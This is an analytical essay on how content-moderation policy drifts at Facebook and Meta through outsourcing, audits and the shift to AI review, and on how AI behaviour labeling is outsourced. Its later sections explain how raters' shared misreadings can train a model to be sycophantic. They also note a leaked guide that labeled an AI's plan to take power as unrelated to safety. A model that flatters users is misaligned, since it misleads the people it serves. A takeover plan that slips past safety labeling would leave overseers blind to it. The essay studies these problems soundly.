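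If Jeudy's estimate is roughly right, either the QAs were often wrong the first time or they often gave in to people who argued. Either way, the final score would partly measure persistence. Cognizant officially barred moderators from lobbying QAs, but two former QAs told Newton that it happened regularly. One of them, Randy, said that five or six times in a year, moderators had waited by his car and threatened to beat him up. Such threats give an auditor a reason to be lenient, though Newton doesn't report that Randy changed a ruling because of them.

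Cognizant later required moderators in Phoenix to get a subject matter expert's approval before they could appeal to the QA. This counts somewhat against the suspicion that vendors simply inflated their scores, because a company that cared only about its score would have made appeals easier.

Appeals might have helped Facebook find unclear rules. Moderators who had lost too many points sometimes took their cases to Facebook for a final decision, so the company that had written the rule saw the disputed reading. But Newton heard that Facebook did not always get through the backlog before Cognizant fired the moderator. Nobody appealed a decision on which the moderator and the QA agreed, so misreadings they shared never reached Facebook through appeals.

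The score also gave moderators a reason to predict the auditor's decision instead of interpreting the policy. A moderator who thought the auditor had misread the rule would usually have scored better by copying the misreading. After losing the argument about the baby, for example, Gray would have protected his score by leaving the next such picture up. This is an inference from the incentives, and it is hard to know how often moderators behaved this way.

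For similar reasons, moderators had little to gain from using their own judgment. Miguel told Newton that he applied the policy diligently even though it often made no sense to him. If he had removed the post about sterilizing autistic people, he would have served the policy's purpose but risked losing a point. Facebook wanted this obedience, which kept moderators' prejudices out of many decisions. But it also meant that the people who saw the most bad results had a reason not to act on what they noticed.

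In its 2018 reply to The New York Times, Facebook said its reviewers were "focused on accuracy, not quotas." The evidence from Phoenix suggests that the emphasis on accuracy was real, and that it was enough to produce these incentives without a quota.

### Why Facebook needed a common measure

Facebook still needed a way to check the work of thousands of moderators employed by other companies. Silver (2018), then Facebook's vice president of operations, gave the company's case in *Who Reviews Objectionable Content on Facebook*. In theory, Silver wrote, "two people reviewing the same posts would always make the same decision." When they didn't, the policy might not be prescriptive enough, or a moderator might have made a mistake. By Silver's account, Facebook therefore audited a sample of decisions every week to find wrong calls, and it audited the auditors too.

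Schultz (2018) argues more generally in *How Do We Measure Our Efforts to Keep Bad Content off Facebook?* that measurement lets a company make decisions without relying on anecdote or intuition. This point is important in a field where most outside knowledge comes from anecdotes. Without a common score, Facebook would have had to judge its vendors by what their managers told it or by whichever mistakes reached the newspapers.

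Facebook used performance figures to monitor its vendors. According to its *Our Commitment to Our Content Reviewers* (2019), it held weekly calls with them and reviewed their performance every month and every quarter. Facebook could see from Tampa's score that it was the North American site that most needed attention. Scores would also have quickly revealed a site whose moderators were ignoring the rules or clicking at random.

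To compare sites fairly, Facebook also needed the QAs to be equally strict and the posts equally hard to judge. A site with lenient QAs would score higher than one with strict QAs, and a team judging nudity would probably score higher than a team judging hate speech. Facebook's recheck of the QAs' decisions could correct for leniency if it covered enough of them.

*An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (Plumb, 2019) says that outside experts found Facebook's audit of its review system well designed, "if executed as described." That condition is important because the moderators' complaints were nearly all about execution. Facebook had given the panel confidential descriptions of its methods and access to its engineers, but had not asked it to audit how people labeled posts.

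Facebook could have kept the score and added a different test. For example, the policy team could have decided a few hundred difficult posts, written down its reasons, and mixed the posts into the queues at every site. If moderators at a site had all misread a rule in the same way, their answers would have differed from the policy team's. This would have taken the policy team time, and it would still have missed mistakes in the rules unless the team judged the posts by the rules' purpose instead of their text.

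### Error rates for the whole platform

The public figures for the whole platform have similar limits. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that more than one in ten moderation decisions were wrong. Even in the full text of his note, which the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020) later released among its correspondence with Facebook, he didn't say how the company had arrived at that figure, only that the rate depended on the type of content. But the figure is close to the results of vendors' audits, where scores between 87 and 92 correspond to error rates of 8 to 13 percent.

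He also wrote that the vast majority of mistakes came from errors in enforcing the policies, not from disagreements about what the policies should be. If his evidence came from audits like Cognizant's, it could hardly have shown anything else, because those audits checked decisions against the policy and could not detect faults in the policy itself.

Barrett's estimate of 300,000 errors a day relied on the number of posts that users and software were flagging by 2020. Zuckerberg wrote in his note that the teams reviewed more than two million pieces of content a day, which would mean at least 200,000 errors a day in 2018. Both numbers are rough guides to scale, and neither separates harmless mistakes from serious ones or random mistakes from drift.

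Meta did not publish a regular error rate until December 2025. A year earlier, Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, told reporters that "error rates are still too high" and that the company too often removed harmless posts (Slashdot, *Meta Says It's Mistakenly Moderating Too Much*). In January 2025 Meta announced changes to allow more speech, and by August it said it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 percent (*Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*).

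Meta then introduced a measure called precision, the share of removals that were correct. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the figures at around 91 and 92 percent by the end of June 2026.

Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that Meta wrongly removed more than 36.5 million items from Facebook, or about 400,000 a day, and 16.2 million from Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. These figures don't show that moderation has become worse since Barrett's estimate, because the two count different mistakes. Barrett counted reviewers' wrong decisions both to remove content and to leave it up, while Meta now counts only wrong removals but includes those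 made by software.

Social Media Today objects that a company that removes far less will naturally make fewer mistakes. This is a good objection to the claim that the number of mistakes fell, but a weaker one to the claim about precision, because precision is a proportion. Meta could still raise its precision, though, by no longer moderating the kinds of post that are hardest to judge.

Precision also excludes everything Meta wrongly leaves up. One moderator described a vendor's office that approved every post nobody there could read, a practice that would not lower Meta's precision.

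Meta's checks on its removal decisions can also be wrong. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff label a sample of removed posts again, sometimes with two people labeling the same post and a third breaking ties. This should reduce careless mistakes, but three people with the same training can still share a misreading.

Another of Meta's figures depends heavily on its labelers. Meta estimates how often users see posts that break its rules by having people label a sample of what users viewed. In the last quarter of 2025, its estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent of views to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers worked, which altered how they labeled the sample. Users may have seen no more nudity than before. The changes presumably brought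 the labelers closer to the written policy, but the estimate could also have risen if Meta had taught them all to read the policy too broadly.

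## Whether outsourcing, rule-writing or scale caused the drift

Between 2009 and 2020 Facebook wrote well over a thousand pages of rules, handed most of its moderation to vendors and grew from about 120 million users to about 2.5 billion. Any of these changes could have caused policy drift, and their effects are hard to separate because they happened together. The researchers who have studied moderation most closely disagree about which change mattered most, and so about what Facebook should have done differently.

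### The case against outsourcing

Sarah Roberts began studying moderators in 2010, after reading a newspaper article about an Iowa firm whose workers screened posts for social media companies. For *Behind the Screen* (Roberts, 2014), she interviewed seven people from three companies between June 2012 and January 2013. Three were current or former contractors at the Silicon Valley campus of a large video platform she calls MegaTech. Two worked for a small Canadian firm that moderated for other companies, and two had worked for an American news site. An acquaintance led her to the MegaTech workers, and an executive of the Canadian firm suggested which of its moderators she could contact, so the sample is not representative.

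Her 2019 book of the same title also draws on research in the Philippines, India, Mexico and Iowa (Gerrard 2020, *Book review*). Roberts promised her interviewees anonymity, and nothing she has published shows that MegaTech is Facebook. In a talk transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Behind the Screen*, she said that people from six firms had told her they were certain MegaTech was their company.

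Roberts is mainly interested in moderators' working conditions, but she also argues that contracting the work out creates distance. She told the Council that there is often a "fairly significant gap" between the people who make the rules and the people who apply them. She also pointed out, in a 2019 interview with The New Yorker excerpted in *The soft underbelly of social media*, that moderators in the Philippines may have to judge a post written in one country for readers in another, about something unrelated to their own lives.

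She also thinks companies benefit from this distance. Outsourcing, she told Barrett, is "a way to achieve plausible deniability," because the people doing essential work "technically aren't even your employees." In her book, as Gerrard quotes it, the phrase concerns companies' responsibility for psychological harm to workers. It seems fair to extend it to mistakes in applying policy. A Facebook vice president, for example, said the vendors' midlevel managers were probably responsible for the practice of approving posts that nobody could read.

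The contractors at MegaTech were much closer to the policy team than Cognizant's moderators were. They worked on the company's campus and met the team once a week. One of them, whom Roberts calls Max Breen, objected about ten times to internal guidelines that did not treat blackface as hate speech by default. The policy team let him speak each time but did not change the rule.

Another contractor, Josh Santos, complained about how MegaTech handled war footage. The company left up graphic videos from Syria because they drew attention to what was happening there, but had contractors remove very similar videos of Mexico's drug war. The policy team told him that the drug war wasn't newsworthy enough. Santos believed the real reason was that one member of the team cared deeply about the Middle East.

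These contractors had seen what the rules did and had told the people who could change them, but had no authority to change the rules themselves. Since the policy team heard both objections and kept its rules, neither case is clearly policy drift. The Mexican case comes closer because, if Santos was right, one employee's interests had narrowed an exception meant to cover newsworthy footage in general.

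The contract terms may have done more harm than distance did. A contractor at MegaTech worked for one year, took a compulsory three-month break, and could then return for at most one more year. Breen knew of only two who had become permanent employees, and the company had apparently promised one of them, an older Arabic speaker, a permanent job from the start. So most people who had learned where the rules failed soon left, and hardly any could join the team that wrote the rules. Facebook's vendors offered different terms, but Roberts says short contracts are common throughout the industry.

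Paul Barrett goes further than Roberts and recommends that Facebook, YouTube and Twitter gradually stop outsourcing moderation. He argues that chaotic workplaces and constant disputes with auditors make moderators' decisions worse, and that outsourcing lets companies neglect countries far from Silicon Valley. He also wants each company to appoint one senior official to oversee both the policies and how moderators apply them.

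Barrett doesn't blame outsourcing for everything. He thinks senior executives would presumably have made the same high-level decisions, such as allowing Holocaust denial, no matter who employed the moderators.

He also recommends doubling the number of moderators. In Phoenix that would have given a moderator about a minute per post instead of less than 30 seconds, which might be enough to notice sarcasm or look up an unfamiliar name. It would not help when a clear rule is wrong, such as one that permits an attack on black children, because the moderator would reach the same decision with more time.

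Facebook had already hired moderators much faster than it gained users. By Barrett's figures, it had about one moderator for every million users in 2013, one for every 378,000 in 2016 and one for every 160,000 in 2020. In 2018, Zuckerberg still put the error rate above one in ten. The hiring may have helped. There is no comparable error rate for 2013, and moderators may have had more posts per user to review by 2018. But these figures give little reason to think that another doubling alone would have been enough.

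### Logistics and systems

Tarleton Gillespie thinks that moderation on large platforms is as much a problem of logistics as of values. A member of Facebook's policy team told him that the work was like that of the parcel company UPS, except that Facebook "delivers deletion packages," and that it was nothing like a classroom or a courtroom.

In Gillespie's account, meaning changes whenever one group hands its work to another. A user disgusted by a video has to choose a category from a menu, so the company receives a label instead of the complaint. The policy team turns a principle into instructions that a reviewer can apply in seconds. Its decisions may take too long to reach reviewers, and it may learn of a growing problem too late.

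A company that employs everyone involved still has these handovers, so Gillespie would expect it to have some of the same problems. He also thinks secrecy makes those problems harder to fix, even for the company. If moderators remove much more nudity one week, users may have posted or reported more of it, or a new group of reviewers may be reading the rule differently. Managers can't tell which of these happened from the total alone.

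In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that platforms make so many decisions that they can't avoid errors, and that choosing a rule also means choosing which kind of error to make more often. For example, a rule that catches more threats will usually also catch more jokes. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she criticizes reformers for concentrating on appeals about individual posts. She would rather have regulators examine how a platform organizes its decisions, and require it to publish its plans and report whether it followed them.

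In Douek's view, an error rate of 10 percent doesn't show drift, because a company might knowingly accept that rate in order to decide quickly. It is more worrying when a company doesn't know which errors it is making, because the mix can then change without anyone choosing it. Facebook was in that position when it lost its guidance on prisoners and couldn't say how many posts moderators had wrongly removed, and hiring the moderators directly would not have given it that number.

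Gillespie's and Douek's accounts can explain more of the failures at Facebook than Roberts's or Barrett's, but they are harder to test because nearly any failure in a large organization involves a handover or a weakness in the system. To choose between the explanations, we need cases where they predict different results.

### Two thought experiments

Suppose that in 2017 Facebook had ended its vendor contracts and hired the same number of moderators itself, with the same internal guidelines and the same few seconds per post. Most of the drift should have disappeared if outsourcing caused most of it, but little should have changed if the rules were the cause. Gillespie would expect some improvement, because there would be one fewer boundary, but would expect some drift to remain.

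Suppose Facebook had kept Cognizant but replaced the guidelines with one page of standards, such as "remove attacks on people because of their race." If detailed rules were the problem, the moderators' decisions should come closer to what Facebook intended. If outsourcing was the problem, the decisions should not improve much and might get worse, because moderators who know little about the policy's purpose would have to rely on that purpose more often. Douek would expect each change to replace one set of errors with another, and would want Facebook to measure both sets.

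Applying the two experiments to cases that really happened gives mixed results. The entries below are judgments about what would probably have followed.

| What happened | Facebook's own staff, same guidelines | Cognizant, one page of standards |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators allowed attacks on black children | Continues | Mostly stops |
| A slide misstated Indian law | Continues until someone who knows the law objects | The slide is gone, but moderators have to guess |
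| An outdated deck protected support for Ma Ba Tha | Continues until someone corrects the deck | Depends on whether moderators know the group |
| A team leader in Phoenix invented a test for choking images | Less likely | Happens more often, on more subjects |
| An office approved posts that nobody could read | Continues if nobody can read them | Continues |
| Facebook lost its guidance on prisoners | Continues | Depends on how moderators understand "support" |

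The first experiment helps most with the choking test, because Facebook's own managers would not have had to worry about annoying a client with questions. They might still have hesitated to bother a busy policy team, so the team leader could have invented the same test. But a question would have been more likely to reach someone who could answer it.

The second experiment would fix the rule about black children, because almost anyone asked to remove racist attacks would remove attacks on black children. It would also bring back the disagreements that led Facebook to write detailed rules. One moderator might delete "Russian generals are butchers" while another leaves it up.

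Until about 2010, Facebook's own employees did nearly all of its moderation. Gillespie reprints an open letter from February of that year, in which a mother of newborn twins complained that Facebook had deleted a picture of her breastfeeding them, along with hundreds of similar pictures. The letter shows that users were accusing Facebook of enforcing its nudity policy senselessly before vendors did much of the moderation, though it doesn't show which rule the moderators applied or whether they applied it correctly.

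A later dispute involved Facebook's leaders. In 2013, when vendors employed most moderators, feminists protested against pages that joked about raping women. According to Barrett, Facebook first insisted that the jokes did not violate its hate speech rules. After large companies threatened to withdraw their advertising, it decided that they did. The moderators who had left the pages up had interpreted the rules the same way Facebook first did.

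In the closest real case to the second experiment, moderators in India were told to remove anything that felt sexual, and it went badly. But some clients have trusted a vendor to apply a general standard. Roberts studied moderators who worked from home for several clients and had to adopt each client's "voice." One of them, Rick, quoted by Gerrard, explained that some news sites might favor gun rights and others gun control, so he had to put his own opinion aside. These moderators mostly reviewed comments on news sites and rarely saw graphic images. Roberts didn't measure how often their decisions matched what the clients wanted, so the example doesn't show how well they applied the standards.

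### Other ways to organize moderation

Other platforms have divided the work differently. Robyn Caplan compared several of them in *Content or Context Moderation?* (2018), based on interviews with people at ten companies and organizations. She found three main approaches:

- Small teams, at companies such as Vimeo and Patreon, discuss difficult posts one at a time. The people who write the policy often sit near those who apply it, or are the same people.
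- Community platforms, such as Reddit and Wikipedia, set general policies and rely on volunteers to write and enforce many of the detailed rules.
- Industrial platforms, such as Facebook and YouTube, separate a policy team from a very large workforce that applies its rules.

Caplan found that small teams could pay more attention to context but had trouble being consistent, while industrial platforms tended to give up context to get consistency. This supports Facebook's claim that a company with billions of users can't moderate as a small one does. But it doesn't separate the effects of scale, rule-writing and outsourcing, because the industrial platforms also have the most detailed rules and the largest outsourced workforces.

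The community platforms are more useful for that purpose. Reddit is very large, but volunteers make most of the decisions in its forums. When a forum's moderators write a rule and apply it themselves, what they do is unlikely to differ much from what they meant. They may change their minds over time, but they have the authority to do so. The company, however, writes Reddit's site-wide policies, and volunteers it doesn't employ have to apply them. Those policies could therefore drift even without a vendor, as Gillespie's account predicts.

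This also suggests that a platform's size matters less than how far removed the people who apply its rules are from the people who write them. Facebook could hardly have copied Reddit's solution, however, because most of its users don't post in separate forums, and a volunteer who runs a gardening group has no authority over what appears on someone's personal page.

### Languages that the policy's authors don't read

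Language is the strongest reason to think that physical and cultural distance matters. In 2020 Facebook supported more than 100 languages, while its moderators together understood a little over 50, according to Barrett. They used translation software for the rest. A literal translation can fail to show that a word is an insult.

Gerrard reports that the Filipino moderators in Roberts's study had to work outside their preferred language and their own culture, and that Roberts considered this extremely difficult. Companies had chosen the Philippines partly because many people there know American English and culture. That knowledge might work tolerably well for moderating an American post, but it would help much less with a post from Ethiopia.

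Vendors were only partly to blame for this. Vendors also ran sites in Kenya and Latvia that mainly reviewed posts from the surrounding regions, and Facebook would have struggled to find as many suitable readers in California. Whether moderators understood a post depended more on whether Facebook had paid for people who spoke the language and sent the post to them than on who employed them. Barrett criticizes Facebook for entering new markets to gain users before it had enough moderators who knew the languages.

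The larger difficulty is that the policy team usually can't check decisions in these languages itself. An American employee can spot a misunderstood rule in a sample of decisions on English posts, but needs a translator or an auditor to check decisions on Amharic posts, and that person may share the moderators' misunderstanding. Misreadings of the rules could therefore last longer in these languages, and fewer would appear in the evidence, because most reporters and researchers who study Facebook work in English.

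### When the vendors changed

Cognizant announced in October 2019, after Newton's reports on its sites in Phoenix and Tampa, that it would stop moderating for Facebook. Facebook kept the work with other vendors rather than hiring the moderators itself. In his June 2020 report, Barrett named Accenture, CPL, Genpact and two others as the companies running Facebook's moderation sites.

If Cognizant's managers had been the main problem, conditions should have improved after the company left. The public evidence isn't enough to tell whether they did, since Facebook didn't publish accuracy scores for each vendor. But in 2021 a former Accenture moderator made much the same complaints as Cognizant's moderators had, which suggests the trouble came more from the outsourcing arrangement than from one badly run company.

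The coronavirus pandemic briefly removed many vendor employees from the process. In March 2020 Facebook sent moderators home, gave some of the most sensitive posts to its own full-time employees and relied more on software for the rest. The software was supposed to stop people from profiting from the virus, but it also flagged posts by volunteers sewing masks for doctors and nurses. This could happen without any vendor misunderstanding the policy, because the software presumably looked for posts offering masks, which was a poor proxy for profiteering.

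Barrett suggested that Facebook treat its employees' work during the pandemic as a trial of in-house moderation. The trial could have tested his recommendation directly if Facebook had compared the employees' decisions with the vendors' earlier ones. But by early May, moderators were already returning to the vendors' offices.

Meta has since made much larger changes to its rules and workforce. In January 2025 it loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender and announced the end of its American fact-checking program. It also said it would generally wait for users to report less serious violations instead of using software to look for them. These changes affected many decisions, but they were policy changes rather than drift because executives made them openly.

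In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on its vendors over the next few years and give AI systems much of the work, including repetitive reviews of graphic posts (Meta, 2026). Employees would still make the riskiest decisions, such as whether to report someone to the police. Meta said the shift would not change the Community Standards. The new systems use large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

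Meta has shifted content review to AI quickly. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June. The 90 percent in that headline seems to refer to work, not staff. According to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, Meta wants AI to take over more than 90 percent of the review of certain kinds of content by the end of the year.

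This is closer to the first thought experiment than Cognizant's exit was, because Meta is relying less on vendors while keeping its public rules. If the vendors caused most of the errors, there should be far fewer errors once their moderators are replaced. The results so far are mixed. In an early test on posts offering sexual services, Meta says its AI systems found twice as many violations as its review teams and reduced the rate of mistakes by more than 60 percent.

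The average improvement is much smaller. In November, Meta said its latest tests showed that AI made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 percent more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). If humans were wrong about 10 percent of the time, AI would be wrong about 8.7 percent of the time, which is a useful improvement but leaves most of the errors.

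Meta's employees gave the Guardian a worse account that month. According to Harrison Dupré's summary, they said AI often misses nuance, particularly outside English, and removes posts that should stay up. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian's report that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Meta denied that its moderation was failing. Both sides could be partly right, because AI could make fewer mistakes on average while making more in hard cases and less common languages. Meta says the new systems cover the languages of 98 percent of people online, whereas the earlier ones covered about 80 languages, but a system can cover a language without understanding its insults.

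These results do not isolate the effect of outsourcing. Meta is replacing many of the vendors' moderators with software rather than its own moderators, and it cut its staff and changed its rules within the same two years. Its figures may also miss faults in the rules themselves, as the vendors' audits did.

According to the Guardian's interviews, a Meta employee repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that the company had disbanded them. In Phoenix, moderators' questions had stopped at managers who worked for a vendor, but this employee worked inside the company and couldn't get an answer either.

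### Which cause explains which stage

Rule-writing best explains the cases where a policy lost its intent when Facebook put it into words. Facebook's rules on black children and white nationalism applied at every site, and its own employees would have had to follow them too. Outsourcing had at most an indirect effect at this stage, by keeping experienced moderators out of the policy team. The rules were partly a response to scale, but scale didn't force Facebook to protect white men and not black children. Facebook later added age to the protected traits when it was no smaller.

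Outsourcing is a more plausible cause of the drift in training and in moderators' decisions. Vendors handled most of both, so one site's interpretation of a rule could spread before anyone at Facebook noticed. The choking test is the clearest example. Large numbers and little time made this worse, and could have had a similar effect at a large site that Facebook ran itself. The shortage of people who could read certain languages also contributed, but it came mainly from Facebook's decision to expand before hiring them.

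The vendors were mostly not responsible for instructions that went out of date or went missing. Facebook's own staff were in charge of the Balkans file, the Myanmar deck and the guidance on prisoners. Scale matters more here, because a company that operates in many countries has many documents to keep correct. But Facebook could have kept one master copy of each rule and put someone in charge of it, so poor maintenance explains these cases better than size alone.

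The available evidence may overstate headquarters' role. Leaked documents preserve bad rules word for word, but a misunderstanding passed on in training becomes public only if someone remembers it and tells a reporter, so there may have been many more local rules like the one in Phoenix. Even so, the best-documented cases show that Barrett's main remedy would have left much of the drift in place.

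None of the three causes fully explains why some errors lasted for years while Facebook corrected others within days. A plausible explanation is that companies moderate mainly to protect their brands, as Roberts told The New Yorker. *Articles repérés par Hervé Le Crosnier* reproduces the passage. Santos similarly said that MegaTech changed its policy only when there was a legal or public relations problem, and recalled that it left up Al-Qaeda videos until a newspaper wrote about them. If Facebook worked in a similar way, it would have corrected drift fastest where the results embarrassed it, and hiring its own moderators would not have changed that.

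## How AI behavior labeling is outsourced, and what its workers report

Some of Accenture's moderators may have been training AI while they worked for Facebook. Joshua Sklar told The New Republic that he worked part of his time in Austin on a team called Ground Truth, which reviewed posts that software had picked out and posts that users had reported. His decisions changed nothing on the site. Several moderators judged the same post, and Sklar said Facebook would use their answers to refine its policy "and possibly train the AI." The training is plausible because Meta said in the Öcalan case that ordinary moderators' answers helped to train its automated systems.

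Asking several people about the same post is a good way to remove careless errors. If each of five moderators is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 94 percent of the time. Like the audits, this doesn't catch a misreading that all five share. A policy team that refined the rule to fit their answers would write the misreading into the policy.

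AI companies now outsource this kind of work on a large scale, though the workers judge what a model wrote instead of what a user posted.

### From a guideline to a trained model

Projects differ, but the work usually goes through five steps:

1. A lab decides how its model should behave and writes guidelines.
2. A vendor, often together with the lab, turns them into project instructions, with examples, a rating scale and an expected time per task.
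3. Workers compare or grade the model's responses, or write better ones.
4. Reviewers, who are often contractors too, check some of the work.
5. The lab uses the labels to train the model or to test it.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked OpenAI documents to describe the third step. Hundreds of contractors review real conversations with ChatGPT. For each one, a contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of responses. The summary could help a reviewer see whether the contractor misunderstood the user or the guidelines.

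Besides supplying workers, vendors sell software for collecting people's scores, and the successful ones work closely with their customers, according to ARI (2025), an American policy group. Some also use vendors of their own. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports that GlobalLogic, which rates AI responses for Google, employs some raters directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms. Smith (2025) reports that Meta finds reviewers for its chatbots through two platforms, Alignerr and Scale AI's Outlier.

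The fifth step lets a fairly small number of judgments affect a great many responses. People can't grade everything a model writes during training. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's judgments, and then use its scores to train the first. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as automating the human judgment process. In the most common version, the reward model gives responses A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), and developers adjust the scores until they fit how often workers chose each response:

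P(workers prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Accidental labeling errors weaken a guideline's effect, while a shared misreading can reverse it. If a guideline is meant always to favor a frank response over a flattering one, and workers pick the wrong one by accident in 10 percent of comparisons, the frank response still wins 90 percent of the time and its score ends up about 2.2 points higher. If most workers have instead come to read "warm" as "flattering," and the flattering response wins 60 percent of the time, the flattering response's score ends up about 0.4 points higher. Training will then make the model more flattering, even though nobody at the lab decided that it should be.

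On other projects, workers write the criteria as well. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a former marketing writer it calls Katya, who took a job with the vendor Mercor. She and several hundred others wrote sample questions, ideal answers, and a detailed list of what made each answer ideal. Labs pay for such lists because software can check whether a program runs but not whether advertising copy is good. Katya was doing some of the rule-writing that Facebook had reserved for its policy team. But managers referred to the company that wanted the criteria only as "the client," and nobody told her what the project was for.

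### Google's Bard raters in 2023

Reporters first described this work in detail when labs were hurrying to compete with ChatGPT. Alba (2023) interviewed six contract workers for the Bloomberg article *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* and obtained some of their instructions. Google had thousands of contractors improving Bard, its chatbot at the time, through companies including Appen and, once again, Accenture.

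The raters judged whether an answer was helpful using six-point guidelines, including specificity, freshness and coherence. They also had to make sure that answers contained nothing inaccurate or misleading, but they could rely on their "current knowledge or quick web search." Some tasks had a three-minute limit. One example in the instructions dealt with the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

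In another example, an answer about Michael Jackson gave the wrong year for his film *Moonwalker*, and under the guidelines, raters were to treat the error as minor. That is reasonable if the user only wants to know who Jackson was. But a rater who concluded from this example that one wrong number matters little would have only a few minutes to realize that an error in a drug dose is serious.

The raters could not ask Google for clarification and could only leave a comment on each task. Everything they heard about the work came through their employer. They didn't know where the answers came from or where their ratings went. Ed Stackhouse, who worked for Appen, said software flagged raters for taking too long. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. Appen did not respond, and Accenture said it does not comment on client work.

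Google also said some of the raters who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. This answers the complaint that Google let non-experts judge facts, but it suggests some raters didn't know which quality they were supposed to judge. The company added that ratings didn't "directly impact" its models' output and were only one of its methods for improving accuracy. If the ratings trained a reward model, they could still have had a large indirect effect.

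### Which stages the newer evidence covers

Leaks and interviews since 2025 have revealed more of the process, but they cover some of the four stages where intent can be lost much more fully than others.

| Stage | Loss of intent in AI labeling | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Documented | Meta disowned parts of its own chatbot standards |
| Training | Reported by workers only | Raters describe little training for unusual tasks |
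| Deciding | Reported by workers only | Raters describe short time limits and unclear scores |
| Going out of date | Not shown | Instructions change often, but no example shows old text producing unwanted labels |

Policy drift also requires the gap between intent and decisions to grow, and none of this evidence follows a gap over time.

### What the companies wrote down

Meta provides the clearest case of written rules failing to capture the intent behind them. *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, an August 2025 Reuters article carried by Global News, describes an internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards." The document, which is more than 200 pages long, sets out what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they build and train its chatbots. It defines permissible responses, which are not necessarily "ideal or even preferable."

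The standards permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children but did not allow a chatbot to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages allowing such conversations after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies," which he said prohibit content that sexualizes children.

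If Stone is right, Meta had one policy and gave the people training its chatbots another, much as Facebook had done in the case of Ma Ba Tha in Myanmar. But according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. They may have missed a few terrible examples in a very long text, or they may have accepted the examples, which the company then disowned when a reporter found them. Facebook's statements about Ut's photograph left it similarly unclear whose intent counted.

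Either way, a contractor who followed the text would have accepted responses that Meta now says it never wanted. Reuters doesn't report how often contractors did so, how they could question a rule, or how Meta scored them. Stone acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently.

Other passages look like Facebook's old rulebooks. Meta banned hate speech by its chatbots but made an exception for statements that demean people on the basis of their "protected characteristics," so a chatbot could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could also invent a story that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, if it added that the story was false. Evelyn Douek told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would allow some of this, since producing such material is different from letting a user post it. Meta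 had no comment on either example, and Stone said the company had not revised other passages that Reuters had pointed out. Meta may have wanted those rules, in which case they are bad policy rather than examples of policy drift.

As with Facebook, a rule can sound absurd and still work. When a user asked for a picture of Taylor Swift topless with her hands over her breasts, the response suggested in the standards was an image of her holding an enormous fish instead. The rule is clear to workers and avoids giving the user anything harmful.

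Surge AI's guide relied on visible features too. Surge hires people through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech, to train other companies' models. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) reported that the company left an 83-page document for these workers open to anyone with the link. Under the guide, a chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" but could give a general answer to "how do people break into office buildings?" The wording stands in for the user's intent. But people locked out of their own office will probably write "I," and a burglar can easily learn to write "people." The burglar wouldn't learn much, though, because the rule allows only a general answer.

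The guide also told workers that claims about AI taking over the world were not dangerous content and should be marked "Unrelated to Safety." A worker who read this rule literally would give the same label to a response in which a model described its own plan to take power, even though a lab would want to know about such a plan. The rule's writer was presumably thinking of users' fears and science fiction.

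Surge's guide improved on the leaked Facebook rules in one respect, by giving workers the reason for a rule. It told them that a chatbot should refuse to write an essay accusing gay people of pushing an agenda but could tell a joke about gay people, because the user might want harmless humor. A worker who knows the reason can apply it to a joke that isn't in the guide.

Surge replied that the document was "several years old" and purely for internal research. It was last updated in July 2024, a year before Inc. found it, though workers could have been using an old guide that Surge kept revising. If Surge used it only for research, the guide provides little evidence of how any released chatbot behaves. Inc. lists Google and OpenAI among Surge's clients, and Futurism mentions Anthropic's Claude as a model that Surge's contractors train. Neither publication connects the guide to a particular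 client, so outsiders can't compare it with what a client intended.

The OpenAI guide that Cox quotes is much closer to a standard. It asks for responses that understand the user's intent, give accurate help and are "clear, natural and appropriately warm." OpenAI also wanted the contractors to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, or less inclined to flatter and agree with users. No visible feature separates appropriate warmth from sycophancy, so contractors have to judge the difference themselves. They sometimes see a summary of what the user has asked ChatGPT before, which gives them more context than Facebook's moderators had. OpenAI says it first runs conversations through software that removes personal information, but concedes that it can remove too much or too little.

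### Learning the instructions

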